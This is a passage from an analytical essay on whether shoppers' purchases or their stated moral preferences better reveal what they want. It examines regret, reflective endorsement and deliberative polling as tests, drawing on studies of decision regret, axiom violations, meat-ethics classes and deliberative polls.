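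This exception is a serious problem for regret as a criterion. People regret a mistake only after recognising it, so those who are most thoroughly mistaken may report no regret, and their answers then look the same as those of people who chose well. Harman describes a similar case in which someone goes on an expedition, finds misleading evidence of a great discovery, and is glad to have gone. In the earlier model, the false belief is a shared error because it both produces the behaviour and removes the regret that would have counted against it. If a shopper buys caged eggs believing that the hens live on grass, and never learns otherwise, a researcher using regret as the test will conclude that the receipts showed what the shopper wanted.

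Later regret may be even harder to use as a test for values, because someone whose values have drifted may not notice for years. In the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user who had taken on a value judgement that was not their own. They warn against reading much into this, because they could see only one conversation at a time and could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm before the conversation ended.

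*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what makes people revise a judgement. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with AI chatbots, and to rate them again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. The fall was only just significant (p = .045), and no other rating changed significantly. With five ratings tested, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone would be about 23% if the tests were independent, and all the data came from eight people.

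The participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe and found parts of it confusing. Both changed their minds because they learned something, and that kind of change should bring a judgement closer to volition. But a participant also reported that the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's flattering tone, which could be a real insight or a change induced by the surveys. A study of regret should therefore record why people changed their minds and skip the first round of questions for some participants, to see whether their later answers differ.

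### Bad choices that people do not regret

Even people who know all the facts may not regret a bad choice, because they want to think well of themselves. Acting against one's own beliefs or self-image causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and people can reduce it by deciding that the act was fine. A shopper who has bought cheap chicken for ten years would have a lot to regret, so they have a strong motive to conclude that the farms can't be that bad. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) describe people as having a special talent for revising their view of an outcome so that it feels better.

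Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, asked subway riders how much worse they would feel if they just missed a train than if they missed it by a wide margin. The riders overestimated how much extra regret and self-blame a near miss would bring, and students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues attribute these errors to people not realising how good they are at avoiding self-blame. Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, also found that people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation, but slightly underpredicted it when they received unexpectedly high marks for coursework.

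These findings show that asking shoppers whether they would regret buying the cheap pack cannot replace waiting six months to see whether they do. Their answer would be a forecast, probably shaped by their moral opinions, whereas regret they actually experience has the benefit of hindsight.

Self-justification is less damaging if it affects every choice equally. A shopper who bought the higher-welfare pack also has a motive to defend the purchase, because it cost three dollars more. If both groups explain away the same share of their regret, the measured total will be too low, but the comparison between them can still be accurate. But people probably have more to explain away after years of habit than after one unusual purchase, and the receipts are a product of habit.

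Harman raises a deeper objection, because in her cases the person is neither mistaken nor making excuses. In one, a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child. If she does, she will love the child and be glad that she did not wait. Harman thinks that this later preference will be entirely reasonable, but that the girl should still wait. The preference depends on love for a particular child, whom she does not yet have when she is deciding.

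The case is a counterexample to a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which would otherwise justify trusting one's later self. Roughly, if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and you will not be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A parallel principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change with whom a person loves and what they are like. In another example, Harman is quite content to be "lazy" and to challenge authority, but imagines joining the Army Reserves, learning to value toughness and respect for authority, and being glad to have joined.

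Checking whether the person would be glad either way is not enough. If the girl waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited, but Harman denies that this makes both choices fine, because waiting would still be much better. Asking which choice would make the person *more* glad does not help either. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family worse off. If she has the child, she will be intensely glad of it, but if she does not, she will feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent.

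A researcher who used regret to judge such decisions would find little of it whatever people chose. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the related worry that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad that their own children exist. The objection is much weaker for groceries, since few people become attached to the food they buy. It could still apply to a change of diet. A shopper who gives up meat and then meets a partner at a vegetarian club will be glad to have given up meat, but the gladness may have nothing to do with animals.

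In all of Harman's cases, someone is glad about a bad choice. She leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was right and turned out for the best in every way they should care about. If that cannot happen, expressed regret would be more informative than a lack of it. But this would apply only to reasonable regret, and people also regret good choices for poor reasons.

### Luck and guilt

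People can regret a choice because of bad luck. Suppose a shopper pays extra for higher-welfare chicken, then the fridge breaks down overnight and the meat spoils. They may well wish they had bought the cheap pack, but that regret isn't evidence of how much they care about hens. For a single purchase, it even fits Yudkowsky's definition of volition, since a shopper who had known about the fridge would not have paid extra. But an AI system that will shop for this person next month should follow their lasting priorities, so it should ignore regret caused by the broken fridge.

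Luck of this kind should mostly average out over many shoppers and purchases, because fridges break down as often for one group as for the other. But it distorts the comparison if one option is riskier, or if the researcher has only a few big decisions to study. Researchers can also reduce the effect of luck by asking "Would you make the same choice again, knowing only what you knew then?" instead of "Are you happy with how it turned out?", because answers to the second question depend more on luck. The Decision Regret Scale, a five-item questionnaire that health researchers use with patients, mixes the two kinds of question. Patients rate whether the decision was right and wise and whether they would make it again, but also whether it did them harm. A patient with a rare complication could report serious harm from a treatment they would still choose.

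Guilt is a harder problem because it does not average out across participants. A shopper who believes that factory farming is wrong will tend to say so in a survey and to feel guilty after buying the cheap pack. Both responses come from the same belief, so they will agree whether or not that belief is part of what the shopper wants. A wish to impress the interviewer can add to this false agreement. Suppose someone whose parents taught them that dancing is sinful says that dancing is wrong, goes dancing anyway, and feels terrible the next day. If they would drop the belief after thinking it through, the dancing was closer to their volition than the statement or the guilt was. Researchers who used guilt as the criterion would conclude the opposite, and would be more confident with more participants.

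Guilt is sometimes informative. If the shopper would keep their moral belief after any amount of thought, their guilt is a sign that the purchase went against their volition. But the feeling alone does not distinguish this shopper from the reluctant dancer. Harman's distinction helps in part, because a researcher can ask people separately whether they feel bad about a choice and whether, all things considered, they wish they had chosen otherwise. Someone who answers yes and then no has felt guilt without regretting the choice in the relevant sense. However, guilty people may find it awkward to admit that they would do the same again.

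### Randomising the choice

The evidence is also incomplete because people experience only the option they took. A shopper who always buys the cheap pack has to imagine what buying the more expensive one would be like, including whether they would miss the money. A researcher can ask shoppers to try each option for a month, but nobody can try both quitting a job and staying in it.

Comparing people who quit with people who stayed is not enough either, because the two groups already differed. Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by letting chance influence the decision. He set up a website for people stuck on a choice, such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. They answered some questions and then flipped a virtual coin. In most cases, the site recommended a change for heads and no change for tails. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed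 the participants two and six months later.

Many of them took the coin's advice. After two months, people who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the difference was 11 points. Because the coin was random, the two groups were alike on average before the toss, and Levitt could estimate the effect of making a change as follows:

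Effect = (average outcome after heads − average outcome after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Dividing is necessary because the coin altered only some people's decisions. If average satisfaction were 0.05 points higher after heads, and heads led an extra 25% of people to change, the estimated effect of changing would be 0.05/0.25, or 0.2 points. This estimate applies only to people whose decision depended on the coin.

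The method changes the answer. In Levitt's 2016 working paper, people who had made a change were happier after two months than people who had not, but the coin-based estimate was close to zero. Happier people, or people with better prospects, may have been more willing to change. After six months the coin-based estimate was positive, at 0.476 points on a ten-point scale, and the whole benefit came from important decisions.

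Two questions in the two-month survey were close to regret. One asked whether participants had made the correct decision, and the other whether they would decide the same way if they could go back in time. Levitt reports that people whose coin toss came up in favour of change gave more favourable answers to both. The questions sound almost identical, but the answers had a correlation of only 0.28. Perhaps people judged correctness by what they had known at the time and used hindsight for the other question. A study's conclusions could therefore depend on which question it included. The correlations with happiness were lower still, at 0.18 and 0.10. That fits the distinction between volition and welfare, since people can stand by a decision that has not made them happy.

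Levitt's estimate depends on the coin affecting people later only through the choice they make. This assumption is reasonable for happiness but less so for regret. Levitt himself suggests that some people may have used the coin to avoid regret, because people regret the decisions they control. Someone who quits a job because of the coin toss and hates the new one can blame the coin, whereas someone who ignores the toss and ends up worse off has an extra reason for regret. His participants were also unusual. Most were young, male and highly educated, many were already fans of his work, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a life decision.

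A version for shoppers could use something less conspicuous than a coin. The researcher would recruit people whose receipts and survey answers conflict, and a shopping app would preselect the higher-welfare pack for a random half of them and the factory-farmed pack for the rest. Prices would stay the same, and anyone could switch. After two months, the researcher would tell everyone how both kinds of farm operate and ask which pack they want the app to select from now on. If the receipts were closer to volition, more of the people who started with the higher-welfare pack should want to change. If the survey answers were closer, more of those who started with the factory-farmed pack should. Random assignment should make habit, luck and self-justification affect the two groups to a similar extent, but it doesn't correct for guilt, which will fall almost entirely on the people with the factory-farmed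 pack.

### Whether regret can settle the comparison

Using later regret to test what a person wants is only mildly circular. Yudkowsky's account of volition appeals partly to predictable regret, so regret and volition agree to some extent by definition. But people regret some choices because of luck or guilt, and fail to regret others because of ignorance or attachment, so regret can easily differ from volition.

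The greater danger is that the wording of the regret test decides the result. Asking whether a purchase was wrong is another moral survey, and counting returned products is another measure of behaviour, so each favours the source it resembles. Asking whether the person would make the same choice again avoids the most obvious form of this circularity. But guilt still biases the answer towards the survey responses, ignorance that was never corrected still biases it towards the purchases, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

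Later regret works best as a test when a choice soon has visible consequences for the person who made it, as when someone buys a television without the right screen. Factory farming doesn't meet those conditions, because the consequences fall on the hens, and a shopper can eat chicken every week for years without learning about them. The researcher has to supply the facts to get a well-informed judgement, so the test depends as much on the quality of the briefing as on the passage of time.

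Regret is therefore too weak to decide alone whether a shopper's purchases or stated moral preferences better reflect what they want, but it is still worth asking about. If a shopper can name something they learned after a purchase that would make them choose differently, that is good evidence that the purchase didn't reflect what they wanted. A report of no regret is very little evidence that it did.

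## Endorsement after reflection as the test

Without waiting for regret, a shopper can compare a year of receipts with their own answers to a moral survey, see where the two conflict, and decide which to stand by. If reflection is the test, the better guide to what people want is whichever of behaviour and stated preferences more often matches what they endorse after thinking the conflict over.

### Wants that people stand by

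The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things, such as a cigarette or a cheap chicken, and they also have wants about their wants, which Frankfurt calls second-order desires. His main example is an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. Frankfurt argues that when this addict takes the drug, the desire behind the act is in an important sense not the addict's own, because the addict has sided with the desire to abstain. Another addict might welcome the craving and try to revive it if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

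Three shoppers could buy the same factory-farmed product and feel differently about it. One wishes the low price didn't tempt them, one is happy to be thrifty, and one has never thought about it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that purchases alone cannot distinguish such people. Frankfurt's account suggests also asking them which of their desires they want to act on.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. Someone who feels guilty about dancing may wish they didn't want to dance, and the wish may be what they should give up. A researcher could ask whether they endorse the wish, but could then ask the same question about their answer. Frankfurt thought the questions end when a person commits decisively to a desire, but he did not say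 how an observer could recognise such a commitment.

Reflective equilibrium gives automatic authority neither to general principles nor to judgements about particular cases. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 for rules of inference, and John Rawls made it central to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Where a person's principles and judgements conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep, and repeat this until the rest are consistent. A shopper might decide that saving three dollars does not justify the suffering, and change their order. Or they might find that they never believed the principle as broadly as they had stated it. Rawls also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, so that they would do more than make their existing views consistent.

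A good reason to use reflection as the criterion is that it leaves the decision to the person, without assuming in advance that either the receipts or the survey answers are right.

### Showing people their own conflicts

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. Savage thought about it, reversed one of the answers and later wrote of having "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. An experimenter can show other people that their choices break a rule they accept, then let them decide whether to give up the choices or the rule.

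Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They tested six axioms, rules that economists treat as basic to rational choice under risk. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers gamble A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires anyone who picks A from a set of A, B and C to still pick A when C is removed. They count breaking an axiom as a mistake if the person would stop breaking it once they understood what the axiom and their choices imply.

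In the first stage, participants said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30, and they had to look at it for at least 30 seconds before answering. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them a reason to answer carefully by applying the selected rules to real choices. If a participant selected transitivity and a dice roll later picked that decision for payment, the participant would choose between A and B and between B and C, and the rule would then determine the choice between A and C. Participants who had not selected the rule would make the last choice themselves. Participants therefore had a reason not to select a rule that might give them a gamble they liked less.

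People might still accept any rule an experimenter shows them (a demand effect). To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control rules, each the opposite of an axiom. The control rule for transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Anyone who selected rules to please the experimenter, or to avoid the effort of choosing, should have selected these too. On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom and about 10% selected each control rule.

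In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the relevant choices from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms. Wanting to follow an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. They broke axioms 30% of the time when they had selected them and 24% of the time when they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. The most popular axiom was, roughly, to take a gamble that offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount as the alternative. 90% of participants selected it, and 85% of them broke it at least once.

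In the third stage, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with a neutral explanation of which choice would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any original or revised decision could determine their pay. Conflicts with control rules appeared in the same format.

| Response to a conflict | Axioms (468 conflicts) | Control rules (124 conflicts) |
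|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between one of their choices and an axiom, they usually decided that the choice had been wrong. Part of this was probably a general willingness to follow whatever rule was on the screen. People who had selected both an axiom and its opposite, which served as a control, changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the control in 19%. This suggests that roughly half of their revisions towards the axioms had to do with what the axioms say.

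The unresolved conflicts also make the result less certain. If participants had eventually resolved that 37% by keeping their choices and dropping the axiom, they would have favoured their choices by 50% to 47%. Some may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. The share left unresolved rose from 31% at the first opportunity for a given axiom to 40% at the last, which could be due to chance, but in a version with more conflicts it rose from 33% to 65%.

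Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people on one axiom, independence. People break this axiom when their preference between two gambles reverses after both chances of winning are cut by the same proportion. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about evenly split between Savage's view and Allais's, changing their gambles in 27% of conflicts and dropping the axiom in 30%.

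### Later tests of the method

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data, allowing for some participants contributing many more conflicts than others and some axioms coming up more often. Their analysis confirmed that people prefer the axioms to the control rules, and that selecting an axiom does not predict following it. But participants were reliably more likely to revise towards the axiom than towards its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

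Some of the other four had too little data for a fair test. Consistency, for example, requires people who choose A over B to do so every time. Only 5% of participants had selected its opposite, which left almost nothing to compare it with.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people, using only the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% selected the axiom, but 51% also selected its opposite, so many participants were either not paying attention or willing to agree to anything. The main result still held, with a smaller effect. People who had broken the axiom revised an average of 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the control rule.

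People rarely revise towards the more complicated axioms, perhaps because they understand an axiom and reject it, or perhaps because they don't see that they have broken it. Bayle and colleagues suspect that complexity is often the cause, because three of the four axioms without a reliable effect involve mixtures of gambles, which people find hard to reason about. Someone who doesn't see a conflict has not reflected on it, so in a test of volition their unchanged choice is not evidence of what they would stand by.

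The case for real disagreement is stronger for independence. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment with real payments and 147 participants instead of 29. People who had broken the rule read an argument for following it, and people who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. About two in five broke the rule both before and after reading, because similar numbers switched in each direction. If either argument can persuade people, then what someone endorses after reflection depends partly on which argument they happened to read.

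Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the axioms. An axiom may look unusually sensible alongside nonsensical control rules. Also, only people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it could revise anything, so those who had rejected it from the start had no chance to confirm their view. Herweg and colleagues removed the control rules, used gambles in which breaking an axiom could spare people regret, and let everyone revise everything.

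Average support for the axioms fell to 61%. In about a quarter of cases, participants broke an axiom and then clearly either corrected their choices or rejected the axiom. They rejected it in roughly 70% of those cases. Herweg and colleagues then excluded, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had, people who rejected the axiom at the start. For transitivity, this exclusion alone reversed the result, lowering the share of violations that looked intentional from 73% to 43%.

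The study's method, though, favours finding intentional violations over mistakes. Participants who broke an axiom and then changed nothing are counted as breaking it intentionally if they had turned it down, and as unclear if they had accepted it. Tired or inattentive people can therefore add to the intentional violations but never to the mistakes. Without control rules, there is also no direct way to tell how much demand effects influenced the answers.

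People's choices seem to fit the axioms better after more time for thought, at least in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). The study asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, some of which were the same choice described in two ways. Students whose answers differed saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose differently. Whenever they had the chance to revise, they could change one answer, both or neither. Among the 237 who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

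These students changed their answers in 46.0% of cases when the answers conflicted, but in only 1.9% when they already agreed. The low second figure shows that they were not revising at random. It doesn't rule out a demand effect, because a student who thinks the experimenter wants consistency will also leave consistent answers alone. Better evidence against a demand effect is that reconsidering did not bring students closer to one of the axioms, which concerns whether people should ignore what might have happened instead. Students who only wanted to look consistent would have moved towards that axiom too.

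When people's choices conflict with a simple principle, they often side with the principle, but how often depends on which principle it is and on how the experimenter sets up the conflict.

### Reflection about eating meat

None of these gambles had any moral content, but a shopper's conflict is partly moral. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied a closer case, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and others the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short video.

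About a week later, 43% of the meat-ethics students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity students. Campus dining cards recorded what 495 of the students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics groups and stayed at 52% in the others. Schwitzgebel, who helped run the study, had predicted no detectable change in purchases. But in a separate test using $10 restaurant vouchers, 10% of each group chose a vegetarian or vegan meal.

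The assignment was only partly random. Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught meat ethics were vegetarians. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical also varied by teacher, from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. The students had all read the same article, so the teachers may have induced some of the change in their views.

Most of the students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) had teachers who were not vegetarians. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and it rose even among students whose teachers had said they ate meat. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group's purchases stayed about the same. This purchase sample was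 small, with receipts from only 113 of the students who took the class.

Judged by the students' views after the class, these results give some support to stated moral preferences as a guide to what people want. Students thought about a conflict between a moral principle and a habit, and on average both their opinions and their purchases moved towards the principle. But the reading argued for only one side, so students may simply have agreed with what they read, although the teaching assistants also raised objections. The charity groups provide a partial check on this. They read an article by Peter Singer against spending on luxuries, and afterwards they were *less* likely than the other students to say they planned to avoid such spending.

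The class also left much conflict between what students said and what they bought. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 34% of students said after the class that they would avoid factory-farmed meat, but 32% of this group's larger purchases still contained meat. The statement they agreed with allowed factory-farmed meat up to once a week, so not all of these purchases went against it. Some students may have given in to temptation, and others may have promised more than they wanted to do. To find out which, a researcher would have to show the students their receipts and ask them, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with gambles.

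The effect may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually rose back to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The students might have returned to what they really wanted, or to their old habits.

Years of practice in moral reasoning do not seem to remove the conflict between what people say is right and what they do. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often. Practice does not make moral judgements much more stable either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people hypothetical cases, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that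 it kills one person instead of five. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effect.

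In reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to correct stray judgements by checking them against their principles. These philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit judgements that depended on the order of the cases. Even if their final views were coherent, they might have been different if the cases had come in a different order.

### When reflection and satisfaction disagree

Thinking about a choice can also leave people less happy with it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, either a humorous one or a painting by an artist such as Monet or van Gogh. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about something unrelated. Around a third of those who had analysed their reasons took a humorous poster, compared with about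 one in twenty of the others. When the experimenters phoned about three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. People can easily say what is funny about a picture of a cat but struggle to say why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with. Students who had to give reasons may have relied on the ones they could express, and their usual tastes returned later.

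A researcher who used reflection as the criterion would conclude that more of these students wanted the funny poster, while one who used later satisfaction would conclude that some had talked themselves into it. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because it includes both better thinking and what people would predictably regret.

The experiment is small, and a few minutes of writing about posters is a poor version of the reflection Frankfurt or Rawls had in mind. People can also be less satisfied with a choice without wishing, all things considered, that they had chosen differently. Still, the result shows that reflection and hindsight are separate criteria and that a study may have to choose between them.

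### Circularity, words and when to stop

Endorsement after reflection is a more circular test than regret, because volition is partly defined as what people would want if they "thought faster" and "were more the people we wished we were". The second phrase is close to a description of Frankfurt's second-order desires. No experiment can therefore show that reflection tracks volition, and a study that defines volition as what shoppers endorse after some procedure will persuade only people who accept that procedure. Supporters of full-information theories, for instance, would also want the shoppers to know all the relevant facts.

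The test may also be circular, because people mostly reflect in words and a moral survey consists of words too. "Cruelty is wrong" is easy to say and defend, but it's harder to explain why a familiar dinner matters at the end of a long day, and a shopper may be embarrassed to try. The poster experiment suggests that preferences of this kind lose out when people have to give reasons, even if they come back later. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, some people changed their gambles to fit an absurd rule, which suggests that a written principle has some influence on people whatever it says. Lay beliefs that a person's true self is morally good could add to that influence when the principle is a moral one.

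A researcher can reduce this advantage by making some of the reflection practical. For example, shoppers could buy and cook each kind of chicken for a month before deciding which to stand by, so that they at least have experience of the meals to draw on.

It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. Benjamin and colleagues do not know whether further sessions would have reduced the inconsistencies below 8.4%, and more than a third of the conflicts with axioms in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment were still unresolved at the end. A shopper might endorse their survey answers after one discussion and their purchases after three. Researchers who see the answers before deciding when to stop can choose the result, so they should fix the number of sessions, the gaps between them and the stopping condition before collecting data.

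To decide when participants have reflected enough, a researcher could compare them with a group who answer the same questions again without any discussion, and stop when the reflecting participants change their answers no more often than this group does. Waiting until nobody changes their mind would not work, because people change their answers even without reflecting, as Boerstler and colleagues found with kidney cases. Matching the comparison group's rate would show that the participants' views had settled, though people who started with different cases or arguments might settle on different views.

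The best reply to the charge that reflection favours stated preferences is that people can revise either their behaviour or their statements. A shopper who sees "factory farming is wrong" next to 49 receipts for factory-farmed chicken can change the order or take back the statement. People do both. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped the axiom in 13% of conflicts between an axiom and their choices, and Herweg and colleagues' participants rejected the axioms they had broken far more often.

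The reply works only if both options are equally easy. Changing an order should take shoppers as much effort as withdrawing a statement, and they should hear the best case for each. The study should include everyone whose signals conflict, since Herweg and colleagues showed how much leaving some of them out can change the result. It also needs something like the control rules, perhaps a pointless principle about packaging, to measure how many people will defer to any principle at all.

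Moral conflicts also differ from conflicts over gambles because the person may not want to follow the principle they break. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had asked for the axioms to govern their choices, so breaking one went against something they wanted. A shopper who calls factory farming wrong has made no such request. They can keep both the belief and the cheap chicken without contradicting themselves, because judging something wrong is not the same as wanting to avoid it. To find out whether shoppers want to act on the belief, a researcher could adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's first stage and ask whether they would let an app buy the higher-welfare pack for them every week, at their own expense. If a shopper says yes and then overrides the app, they have a real conflict to reflect on. If they say no, their moral statement may be sincere, but it did not express what they wanted to buy.

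## Opinion shifts in deliberative polls as the test

A shopper who reflects alone may never hear the best case against their own view. In a deliberative poll, people hear that case from others who disagree with them before they answer a survey again. If their answers tend to move towards what their purchases implied, that is some evidence that behaviour is the better guide to what they want, while a move towards what they said in a moral survey is evidence for stated preferences.

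The test is partly circular, as reflection is, because Yudkowsky's definition includes having "grown up farther together". But the definition does not determine which way opinions will move.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, and the first poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. According to *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, interviewers surveyed a random sample of 869 British voters, then invited them to a weekend event, offering expenses, £50 and the chance to appear on television. The 301 who came were much like those who did not, though they knew slightly more about politics and the law.

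Before the event, participants received a booklet setting out the main proposals on crime and the arguments for and against each. In Manchester, the organisers assigned them at random to small groups, where trained moderators made sure competing arguments came up. Participants spent about five and a half hours in these groups and five hours questioning experts and politicians from the three main parties. At the end, they answered the same questions as at the start.

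Many later polls have added a control group of people who answer both surveys but do not attend. Without one, a researcher cannot tell the effects of the event from those of the news, or from people's tendency to answer differently the second time.

Fishkin argues that ordinary polls record people's opinions even when they have hardly thought about the subject. A deliberative poll is meant to estimate what the public would think if it knew more and thought harder. In everyday life, people mostly discuss politics with others like themselves, so random groups and balanced panels expose them to views they would otherwise avoid. Luskin and colleagues suggest that the direction in which opinions move may matter more than where they end up, and they do not claim that a weekend of deliberation turns anyone into an ideal citizen.

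### Using a shift to compare the two signals

Standard deliberative polls cannot compare behaviour with stated preferences, because they record only opinions. A researcher would also have to collect data on behaviour, such as a year of receipts, before participants see any briefing. Participants would also answer a moral survey and a direct question about what they want, such as how many of their next ten packs of chicken should be higher-welfare.

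Let A₁ be the average answer to the direct question before the event and A₂ the average afterwards. The effect of deliberation is then

Shift = (A₂ − A₁ for participants) − (A₂ − A₁ for controls)

Suppose some shoppers' receipts conflict with their answers to the moral survey. The receipts imply that they want 1 pack in ten to be higher-welfare, while the survey, converted to the same scale, implies 8. Asked directly, they say 6. After the event, participants say 5 and the controls still say 6, a shift of −1, towards the receipts. But 5 is closer to 8 than to 1, so a researcher who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the moral survey was the better guide.

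The direction of the shift is the fairer measure because the direct question is also a survey question, so its answers will probably start near those in the moral survey, and a weekend of deliberation seldom moves people far. But direction can also mislead, since people who give an extreme first answer tend to give a more moderate one later, whether or not they deliberate. Subtracting the control group's change should remove most of this effect.

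The question must also be about what participants themselves want. Deliberative polls usually ask what the government should do, and shoppers who want a law against cages may still not want to pay extra on their own.

### How far opinions move

In Manchester, average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Participants' score on seven factual questions also rose, from 52% to 62%. The poll had no control group, but Luskin and colleagues point out that nothing obvious in the news could explain the changes. In a later American poll, most of the significant changes remained after a comparison with people who had not attended.

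*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) used better data. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Sanders compared them with 729 people from a separate sample who did not attend, and surveyed both groups again about two months later.

| Opinion (0–10 scale) | Participants before | Participants two months later | Controls before | Controls later |
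|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for immigration | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Priority of climate over economic growth | 5.87 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Sense of being European | 7.11 | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |

After adjusting for people's initial views, education, politics and other characteristics, Sanders estimated that attending raised support for immigration by 0.38 points and the priority given to climate by 0.37. The climate estimate depends on these adjustments, because the unadjusted difference between the two groups' changes is only 0.21. The shifts were small but persisted after people went home. Support for immigration rose slightly after the event, while the climate figure fell from a peak of 6.65.

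More than half of the climate figure's rise to that peak came before participants arrived. They had agreed to attend and received briefing materials, so some had probably started reading and talking about the subject. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of the discussions from that of this preparation. They brought together 132 people from the New Haven area of Connecticut to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property-tax revenue. A random half discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed taxes first. Everyone answered questions about both issues between the two discussions.

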